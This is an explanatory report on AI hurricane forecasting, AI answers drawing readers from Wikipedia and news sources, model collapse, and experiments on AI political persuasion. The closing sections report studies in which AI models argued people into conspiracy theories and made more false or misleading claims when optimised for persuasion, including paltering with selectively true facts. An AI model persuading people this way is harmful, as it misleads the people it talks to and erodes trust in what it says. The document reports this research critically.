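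Forecasters compare several models and write the official forecast themselves. They also consult blends of models, which the Center calls consensus aids. One of these, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its usual errors. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that the Center added DeepMind's model to some of these blends in 2026 (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times). Blending works best when the models make different mistakes, and the same is true of blending human and AI forecasts of world events. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, expects physics and AI models to complement each other for this reason (*A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, National Weather Service).

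The official forecast also has to be steady. Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. A county can't keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation, so the Center prefers to change its forecast gradually, knowing this makes it somewhat less accurate. In September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest average error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii. But its predictions jumped around at first, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

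This makes the comparison of average errors slightly unfair to the forecasters, who are trying to do two things at once, but it doesn't explain a gap of 30%. The forecasters could probably have given DeepMind's model more weight, but in 2025 they were still learning when to trust the new model, so their caution was reasonable.

### Why adoption went well

The Center could judge DeepMind's model quickly because each forecast covers at most five days and can then be checked against what the storm did. The Center made 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, a relatively low number for a year, and each one covered several points in time.

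The National Hurricane Center was also scoring forecasts long before it used AI. It publishes a database of its individual forecast errors going back to 1970. It compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, which avoids the problem ForecastBench has in comparing new AI systems with superforecasters' answers from 2024. The Center could therefore identify a good new model within a season or two, and an established model's reputation gave it little protection. This makes trust lock-in unlikely. Most people who rely on hurricane forecasts will never test a weather model, but they don't need to, because the Center does and publishes the results.

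Readers can use the scores to check claims about the forecasts, including the Center's. Hogsett said in early 2026 that the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model, but the Center's table shows DeepMind ahead on Atlantic storm paths at every interval up to four days. Lowry wrote in June that DeepMind had beaten the official Atlantic forecasts of wind strength at most intervals in 2025, but the table shows it ahead at only three of the eight.

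The scores could be somewhat biased, because the Center decides after each season where the storms really were. Two of the four people who compiled the 2025 scores, John Cangialosi of the Center and Jonathan Martinez of Colorado State University, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. But the final record of a storm's position usually differs from what forecasters saw at the time by ten miles or less, which is too little to explain DeepMind's lead at three days.

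As a public body, the Center also has to answer for its results. US law requires it to set performance goals, and Cangialosi and colleagues report that it missed the two they describe for 2025. The average two-day error for Atlantic storm paths was 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52, and the error for wind strength was 13.7 knots against a goal of 10. The Center's public maps also reflect its past accuracy. They show a "cone" where the middle of a storm will probably go, made up of circles for different forecast times. Forecasters make each circle large enough to have contained two thirds of the actual storm positions over the previous five years. The two-day circle for the Atlantic shrank by 8% for 2026.

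### Storms unlike those in the data

Average scores reveal little about how well a model forecasts rare storms, which do much of the damage. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total on record, so even a long archive contains few examples of the strongest storms. Kieu (2026) adds in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* that hurricanes often develop over open ocean, where direct measurements are sparse and satellites capture only part of a storm. Hurricane Polo strengthened from a tropical storm to Category 5 within 24 hours off Mexico in September 2026. In 2025, DeepMind's model was the best at predicting such rapid strengthening two or three days ahead, but it performed poorly at shorter range.

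The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a public body, had a worse problem with its own AI model. In 2025 the model predicted storms' paths very well but was no better than the simple baseline at predicting their strength. It had been trained on a reanalysis that tends to make hurricanes too weak, and it reproduced that error. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that cut the error by a factor of three when its developers tried it on the 2025 storms. DeepMind had avoided the problem by also training its model on recorded wind speeds.

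Nobody knows how well AI models will forecast storms in a much warmer climate. They learn patterns from past weather, and those patterns may change even though the laws of physics won't. Hurricane Melissa is encouraging because it was extreme and the model still forecast it well.

### What the model depends on

DeepMind's model is cheap to run partly because others pay for the data it uses. It starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere made by the European Centre's physics-based system, and it was trained on a reanalysis from the same system that goes back to 1940. Governments pay for most of the satellites, aircraft and weather stations that supply the observations for both. If a government cut this funding because AI forecasts were so good, the forecasts would eventually get worse.

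Models that share a starting point can also share errors. If the European snapshot puts a weak storm in the wrong place, the European physics model and DeepMind's model will both start from that mistake.

Google supplies its forecasts under a research agreement, in which NOAA evaluates new versions and Google hosts the website that displays the forecasts. The company could change its priorities or terms, and it can change the model, as it did in September 2025, in the middle of the hurricane season. That update seems to have improved the forecasts, but the season's score now combines two versions, and forecasters may use neither the next year.

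In August 2026 Google DeepMind made the model from the 2025 season, along with a later version, free for anyone to run. If the company withdrew, the Center could keep using these models, but it would need its own engineers to maintain them and would miss later improvements. By September Google was displaying forecasts from an experimental successor. The Center could also use AI models from NOAA and the European Centre, though they are less accurate for hurricanes.

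Forecasters might also lose skills they stop using. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that he is uneasy about not knowing why the model gets the right answer. Forecasters who don't understand why a model is right will have trouble recognising its errors. Franklin considers DeepMind's model harder to use in some ways than the main physics models. Brown argues that specialists matter more than ever because they examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

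The Center's scores might not reveal a loss of skill among its forecasters. If they copied the forecasts from DeepMind's model, their average errors would probably fall, and the loss would show only when the model failed badly and nobody corrected it. The Center could check for this by having forecasters predict some past storms without AI each year and comparing their results over time.

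## AI answers and the public sources they depend on

DeepMind's hurricane model needs observations that governments pay for. Chatbots and AI search summaries similarly depend on encyclopedias, forums and newspapers, which volunteers, donors and publishers support. But readers who get what they need from an AI answer have less reason to visit those sources, which need visitors to survive.

### How a question gets answered

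Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many times the Thames Barrier has closed. An answer that comes only from the model's training has no traceable source, and it will be out of date if the barrier has closed since the training data was collected.

Many AI systems search the web before answering. They turn the question into search terms, pick out relevant passages from the results, and add them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. Searching brings in newer facts, but it may return a bad page, or the model may misread a good one or link to a page that doesn't support its claim.

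Older search engines listed documents and left readers to compare them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a single fluent answer hides the differences between sources and makes evaluating them optional. Few readers seem to evaluate them. Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* describes a Pew analysis of 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

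A two-week field experiment with 1,000 users also found that summaries substantially reduced clicks (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Non-experimental comparisons are harder to interpret because Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, which would get fewer clicks anyway.

### Wikipedia's missing readers

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8%. The figure compares March to August 2025 with the same months of 2024, according to *Wikipédia à l'heure des innovations numériques* (2026), a post on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog. Articles that answer a single factual question lost more traffic than average.

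The Foundation has since become more cautious. *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026), published in November, confirms that human readership is falling, mainly because fewer people arrive from search engines, but gives no figure for the decline. Many bots imitate human readers, and the Foundation got better at detecting them in March 2025 and again in June 2026. It can't apply the newest method to data more than 90 days old because it deletes detailed logs to protect readers' privacy. Part of any apparent fall may therefore come from excluding bots that it used to count as people.

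*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on traffic to Wikipedia. Google made these summaries standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until after that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers therefore compared traffic to about half a million English articles with traffic to their German versions, and made the same comparison for a similar number of articles with French versions.

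The average English article in the German comparison received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before May 2024 and 3,559 from May to December. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8%, from 624 to 557. If the English articles had lost the same percentage, they would have received about 3,764 visits, so the shortfall was 5.45%. In the French comparison, it was 4.82%. Across English Wikipedia, this comes to about 100 million lost visits a month.

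If only American readers were affected, and they also account for 40% of search visits, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. The main weakness is that something else in 2024 might have reduced English searches but not German or French ones. For example, an American news event could have raised traffic before May. The estimate has also changed a lot since earlier versions of the paper, which used daily page views and put the decline at about 15%. Google objects that Wikimedia's data combines all search engines, but this matters less because Google has about 90% of the market.

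Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, studied chatbots instead of search summaries. They asked GPT-3.5 to write encyclopedia entries for the titles of popular, recently created Wikipedia articles, and measured how closely its text resembled the real articles. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, views of the articles it could imitate well barely changed, while views of the others rose. One would expect this gap if readers were asking ChatGPT instead, but attributing it to ChatGPT requires assuming that views of both groups would otherwise have risen together.

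### From readers to editors and donors

Wikipedia recruits its volunteers from its readers. In *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board describes how a reader notices an error or a gap in an article and clicks "edit". Readers also see the banners that bring in most of the donations. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, adds that some editors keep going because they can see that people read their work. If fewer people visit Wikipedia, errors could go uncorrected for longer, and the AI answers based on its articles would get worse.

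New registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. Established editors did much of this work. AI can't have started the decline in registrations, since it began years before ChatGPT. Henner argues that AI has sped it up, but puts more weight on younger people's preference for scrolling through short pieces of content.

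Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied almost 25 years of editing on English Wikipedia, up to July 2025, in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*. They found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the work of running the site, such as debating its policies. They saw some short-term changes after ChatGPT's launch but little evidence that it altered long-term trends. Lyu and colleagues likewise found only weak signs that editing had fallen on articles ChatGPT could imitate.

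So far there is good evidence that AI reduces visits, but little evidence that it reduces editing. It may be too early to tell, because most current editors became readers long before chatbots existed, and a shortage of new editors would show up only as the older ones left.

AI also adds to the Wikimedia Foundation's costs. Bots produced more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Search Engine Journal reports that bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which the Foundation can serve cheaply from copies stored near the reader. Bots also collect obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres.

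### Stack Overflow and news sites

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, where other programmers answered them in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimate that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, relative to similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less useful. A worldwide slump in programming would have affected the Russian and Chinese sites too, and a general loss of interest in such forums would have affected the mathematics forums. The comparison can't rule out causes specific to Stack Overflow, such as dissatisfaction with how its moderators treated newcomers.

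*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the decline has continued since. It points out that programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents. In that case the knowledge would survive, but strangers couldn't find it with a search. When a programmer fixes a rare bug with a chatbot's help, the next person with that bug has to start again, unless the AI company learns from the conversation.

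When news publishers lose readers, they also lose advertising and subscription revenue. Nic Newman reported for the Reuters Institute in January 2026 that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by about a third in a year. That figure has no comparison group, so it can't show how much AI summaries contributed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate for Wikipedia is much smaller, but they calculate that a loss of that size would cost a website with Wikipedia's traffic and ordinary advertising between $10.8 million and $37.1 million a year.

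Services that repackage other people's work can bring readers to the original as well as take them away. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, traffic to Spanish publishers fell, because the service had been sending them visitors. Reddit, a discussion site that AI Overviews often cite, gained comments and commenters after its communities appeared in the overviews. A summary seems most likely to hurt a source when it contains everything the reader wanted, such as a date or a definition, and most likely to help when it introduces readers to a discussion they want to join.

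### How accurate the answers are

If AI answers were often wrong, it would matter more that readers no longer visit the original source. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest test of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

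Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated facts. Some answers still named Francis as pope weeks after his death, the kind of mistake to expect when a model relies on its training for something that has changed. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

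These figures describe free products in mid-2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in a few months. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for an audience, and they didn't test how often people make mistakes when they read the news themselves. Still, journalists were well placed to spot misquotations of their own reporting that most readers would miss.

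In a newer test, the AI company Oumi checked more than 4,000 of Google's AI Overviews on simple factual questions for *The New York Times*. It found that 91% were accurate in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. But more than half of the accurate ones linked to pages that didn't fully support them. A reader who clicked the links might wrongly conclude that the answer was false, or might accept it without having confirmed it.

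### Bogus papers and planted pages

An answer can also report its source faithfully and still be wrong because the source is bad. ERR News' *Effect of research paper mills enough to start affecting LLM query results* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a language model to assess retracted or otherwise questionable papers. In more than 6,500 assessments, the model never mentioned a retraction. Developers could fix much of this by having their systems check papers against a database of retractions, which already lists about 61,000 from 2010 to 2025. Bogus papers that nobody has retracted are harder to deal with. Anton Sokolov of Tallinn University of Technology estimates that in June there were more than 20,000 such papers among those flagged by one screening tool, though the count is preliminary and a flag isn't proof of fraud.

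Fabricated references make the problem worse, because a chatbot may present an invented paper as evidence after finding it cited in a real one.

Some people publish false pages on purpose. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false stories from a pro-Russian network called Pravda, which publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly in response to questions about which better sources had published little.

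The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network was spreading. Their results are consistent if planted pages succeed mainly where they have little competition. A planted page about a major election competes with thousands of news reports, while one about an obscure official may be the only page the search finds. Wikipedia and local newspapers supply many of the pages that fill such gaps, so a decline in either would make it easier for planted pages to succeed.

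### How much new text is AI-written

Estimates of how much new web text AI writes vary widely, partly because they count different things. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, sampled 65,000 English-language articles and estimated that by late 2024 AI was writing about half of new articles. Ahrefs, which sells search software, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. It found some AI text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. For US news articles, Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate of about 9%, which includes articles that AI wrote in part.

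All these estimates depend on software that detects AI text. Graphite found that its detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed under 1% of the AI articles Graphite had generated to test it. Suppose a detector with these error rates checks 1,000 articles, of which 100 are AI-written. It will flag about 99 of those and 36 of the 900 human ones, so more than a quarter of the articles it flags will be human-written. Researchers who know the error rates can correct the estimated total, even though they can't tell which articles the detector got wrong. But they can't easily correct for text that a person has edited or that comes from a newer model than the detector was tested on.

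AI text also reaches fewer readers than its volume suggests. Graphite found that 86% of the articles in Google's search results were human-written, so search engines seem to filter out much of the AI text.

### Training AI on AI text

AI text on the web can end up in the training data of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. The results got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers call this model collapse. Rare words and facts tend to disappear first, because a model's output seldom includes them.

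A bell curve shows how this works. Start with one whose variance, a measure of its spread, is 1. Draw ten numbers from it, then fit a new curve using their average and their average squared distance from that average. Draw ten numbers from the new curve and fit again. Ten numbers often include no extreme values, and on average they lie closer to their own average than to the curve's true centre, so the fitted curve tends to be too narrow. With *n* numbers per round, the expected variance after *t* rounds is:

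(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup>

With ten numbers, this is 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.12 after twenty. With 1,000 numbers, it is still 0.98 after twenty rounds, so the loss is much slower when each round has more data.

The usual reply is that the old data can be kept. If each new curve is fitted to all the numbers drawn so far, round *k* multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(*k*²*n*). With ten numbers per round, the expected variance is still about 0.85 after twenty rounds, when only 5% of the numbers come from the original curve, and it never falls below 0.84. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same pattern in language and image models. Performance kept getting worse when AI data replaced the old data, but not when the two were combined.

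AI text can harm a model even without causing total collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically in *Strong Model Collapse* that even one AI-generated example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their result assumes that the developer uses the AI examples without checking them. When someone can pick out the good ones, for instance by running code or checking a proof, AI-generated data can improve a model, and developers now use a great deal of it. The danger is therefore greatest for subjects where good text is hard to tell from bad, such as history or politics.

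Old archives also can't supply new facts. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would be safe from model collapse but have no information about the latest drugs or laws. Somebody has to keep writing reliable new material, which is one reason to protect sources such as English Wikipedia, where editors decided in March 2026 to block LLM-written content.

### An economic model of knowledge collapse

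People might also stop producing new knowledge because AI makes learning seem unnecessary. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who fixes a bug in their own software also learns something that could help others.

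The model assumes that people share general knowledge, but that each person's contribution is too small to affect their own decisions. They therefore make an effort only for the sake of the case in front of them. AI gives advice about that case and, in the basic version, adds nothing to general knowledge. Advice about a case is assumed to be worthless to someone with no general knowledge. If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, next year's stock is:

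1 / (*S* + 1/(*X* + *kNe*))

Here *e* is the effort each person makes, *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *k* is how much their effort adds, and *S* is how fast the world changes and makes knowledge obsolete. Better AI lowers *e*, so it lowers the stock.

Whether the stock shrinks or disappears depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The turning point is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4%. Suppose knowledge is already scarce, people are doing just enough to maintain it, and half of it is then lost. In the model, maintaining the remaining half takes only a quarter of the previous effort, but the reward for effort falls by 29%, because effort is less useful when there is less general knowledge. If the elasticity is 2, people cut their effort to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, and knowledge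 recovers. If it is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps falling.

Below an elasticity of 4, better AI reduces general knowledge but can't eliminate it. Above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it, but only if the accuracy of AI's advice stays below a certain level. Above that level, general knowledge eventually falls to zero no matter how much the society starts with, and the advice becomes useless too. People can therefore be better off with moderately accurate AI than with very accurate AI.

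*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, concludes that a society at risk would need a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild its knowledge, then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

That would be hard to justify on present evidence. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity, and 4 is a very strong response. They expect it to vary between occupations, since licences, legal duties and reputations keep doctors and engineers learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people never pass on what they know. The model also assumes everyone has the same preferences, but a small number of enthusiasts write much of Wikipedia, and they seem unlikely to stop because a chatbot gives good answers.

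The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is already false. Cryptographers learned something new from Claude's attack on HAWK, and people may use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems. Acemoglu and colleagues tried a version of their model in which AI produces some general knowledge. After a collapse, society still has the amount AI produces instead of none, and if AI produces enough, the problem could disappear.

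The model's conclusion that pooling knowledge more effectively always helps is easier to accept. Better pooling makes each person's effort more useful to others and raises the level of AI accuracy that a society can tolerate. Sites like Wikipedia and Stack Overflow pool knowledge in this way, so supporting them would be sensible even if the rest of the model is wrong. Several pools may also be better than one. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a related model and finds that AI systems trained on local or specialised information improve what people learn more reliably than a single global system does.

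### What readers gain, and who pays

English Wikipedia loses 100 million search visits each month, many of them presumably because people found their answer sooner. This benefit appears in traffic figures only as a loss. An AI answer can also explain a technical article in simpler words, respond to follow-up questions, and help someone who can't afford a lawyer or has no doctor nearby. Workplace studies suggest that people with less expertise often gain most from AI. In a study of customer-support workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), those with an AI assistant solved problems faster, and the least experienced improved the most.

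The gains may be largest for people whose languages have few good sources. Henner reports that Wikipedia has 80,000 articles in Swahili, which has about 100 million speakers, and 160,000 in Hindi, which has 600 million. It has about seven million articles in English. A chatbot can answer a question in Swahili using an English article that has no Swahili version, though a reader who doesn't know English will find the answer hard to check. Translation can't help where no article exists in any language. Volunteers raised women's share of the biographies on French Wikipedia from 14% in 2016 to 20% in 2024 by writing missing articles, which AI answers could not otherwise draw on.

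AI companies could pay for some of this work. Wikimedia Enterprise already sells them fast, reliable access to articles, which remain free for everyone else. Its customers include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but it brought in only $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, according to Search Engine Journal. The Wikimedia Foundation limits this income to 30% of its revenue. The money can pay for servers and staff, but volunteers write the articles, and the Foundation will need new ways to recruit them if fewer readers visit the site and see that they can edit it.

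## Experiments on how AI changes people's beliefs

Since 2024, researchers have shown in controlled experiments that a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI can noticeably change people's political views. They have also found that most AI models, when instructed to, will argue people into conspiracy theories about as effectively as out of them.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to either a conversation with an AI system instructed to argue for the statement or a control conversation on a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Some researchers follow up with participants weeks or months later to see how much of the change has lasted.

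Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasion group ends at 62 and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 points, because the persuasion group would have risen two points anyway. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

Dropouts can still distort the result. If people who dislike the AI's arguments leave before the second rating, the AI will look more persuasive than it was. Researchers can test for this by assuming that everyone who left kept their original opinion and seeing whether the result changes.

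### What made AI more persuasive

The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid. In a typical condition, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group.

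The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
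| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A model that size can run on a laptop, so a group doesn't need a large company's permission or budget to run a persuasive AI system. The method added much less to the leading commercial models.

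Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, adding no more than a point in any version. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and some were also trained on details such as age and party.

The number of factual claims mattered far more. Instructions to use facts worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

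### More claims, less accuracy

An AI system with web search judged 81% of the models' claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

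Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. This AI would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person would therefore encounter between six and seven false claims instead of about one, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of about five.

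The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones helped. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The false claims more likely appear because a model looking for another 15 facts runs out of well-supported ones and uses weaker ones.

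If he is right, developers could make models more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the study, models trained to imitate successful conversations became about five percentage points more accurate and stayed just as persuasive.

### Elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments about real elections. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to the health site The Doctor Will See You Now. Similar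 experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew so much about both candidates.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. They add, in a passage quoted by Nature Asia, that this can happen even when a model is explicitly told to be truthful, because its knowledge is uneven. An instruction to be accurate may therefore help one side more than the other, which would make it hard to get both sides to trust the same AI system.

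### Experts, donations and petitions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

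The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't reliably improve their results. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed, in messages of about 55 words instead of 294, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This is stronger evidence than the earlier study's correlations that volume matters, because the researchers deliberately changed how much the AI could write.

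Participants could hardly tell when an AI or human persuader was making things up. Their sense that a persuader had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were false, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect correlation.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

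A change of opinion also doesn't necessarily lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and telling the AI to use facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it. A campaign may therefore need a different kind of AI to get its supporters to act than to win over opponents.

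### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether AI could correct belief in conspiracy theories, which has a reputation for resisting evidence. Many psychologists thought that these theories persist because they meet emotional needs. The team suspected instead that the counterevidence had been too general. Believers described a theory and their reasons for accepting it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to those reasons.

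Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. He thinks the needs that attracted them to it remain.

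In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as they had described, and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in one experiment and 1,346 in the other, and the reduction of about 20% still held. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. Those experiments are better evidence than the correction because they used different participants.

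The same group also tested the method on conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. These cases were harder because nobody had yet assembled the kind of counterevidence that exists for older theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that AI could still reduce belief. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot told people when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, and asked questions that made them examine their own reasoning. That is probably the best anyone can do in the first hours after an attack, when the authorities have released few facts.

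The ability of language models to reduce conspiracy beliefs through conversation doesn't seem to depend on people's attitudes to machines. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person.

### Talking people into them

A model that can find good arguments against a theory might also find good arguments for it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Half of them, chosen at random, then talked to an AI system that argued for the theory, and the rest talked to one that argued against it. The researchers later corrected any false claims the AI had made.

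In the first test, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when debunking one. The standard version, with its safeguards in place, had about the same effects and complied with the instruction to promote a theory 97% of the time.

The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so the other 85% must have raised it by about 8 points, compared with 12 without the instruction. Slightly more than half of the reduction in promotion's effect therefore came from weaker arguments, and the rest came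 from the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory.

Even this honest version moved people in the wrong direction on average, by choosing facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context. Fact-checkers can't easily catch this practice, known as paltering, because each sentence is true. Rand made the same point about the election experiments in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

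Some other results are more encouraging. With the unguarded model, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. After an immediate correction, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

People were also more cautious about what they would post. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking, but rose by less than nine points after promotion, even with the most effective model. These were only mock posts, but a false belief will spread more slowly if people keep it to themselves.

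### Measuring asymmetric persuasion

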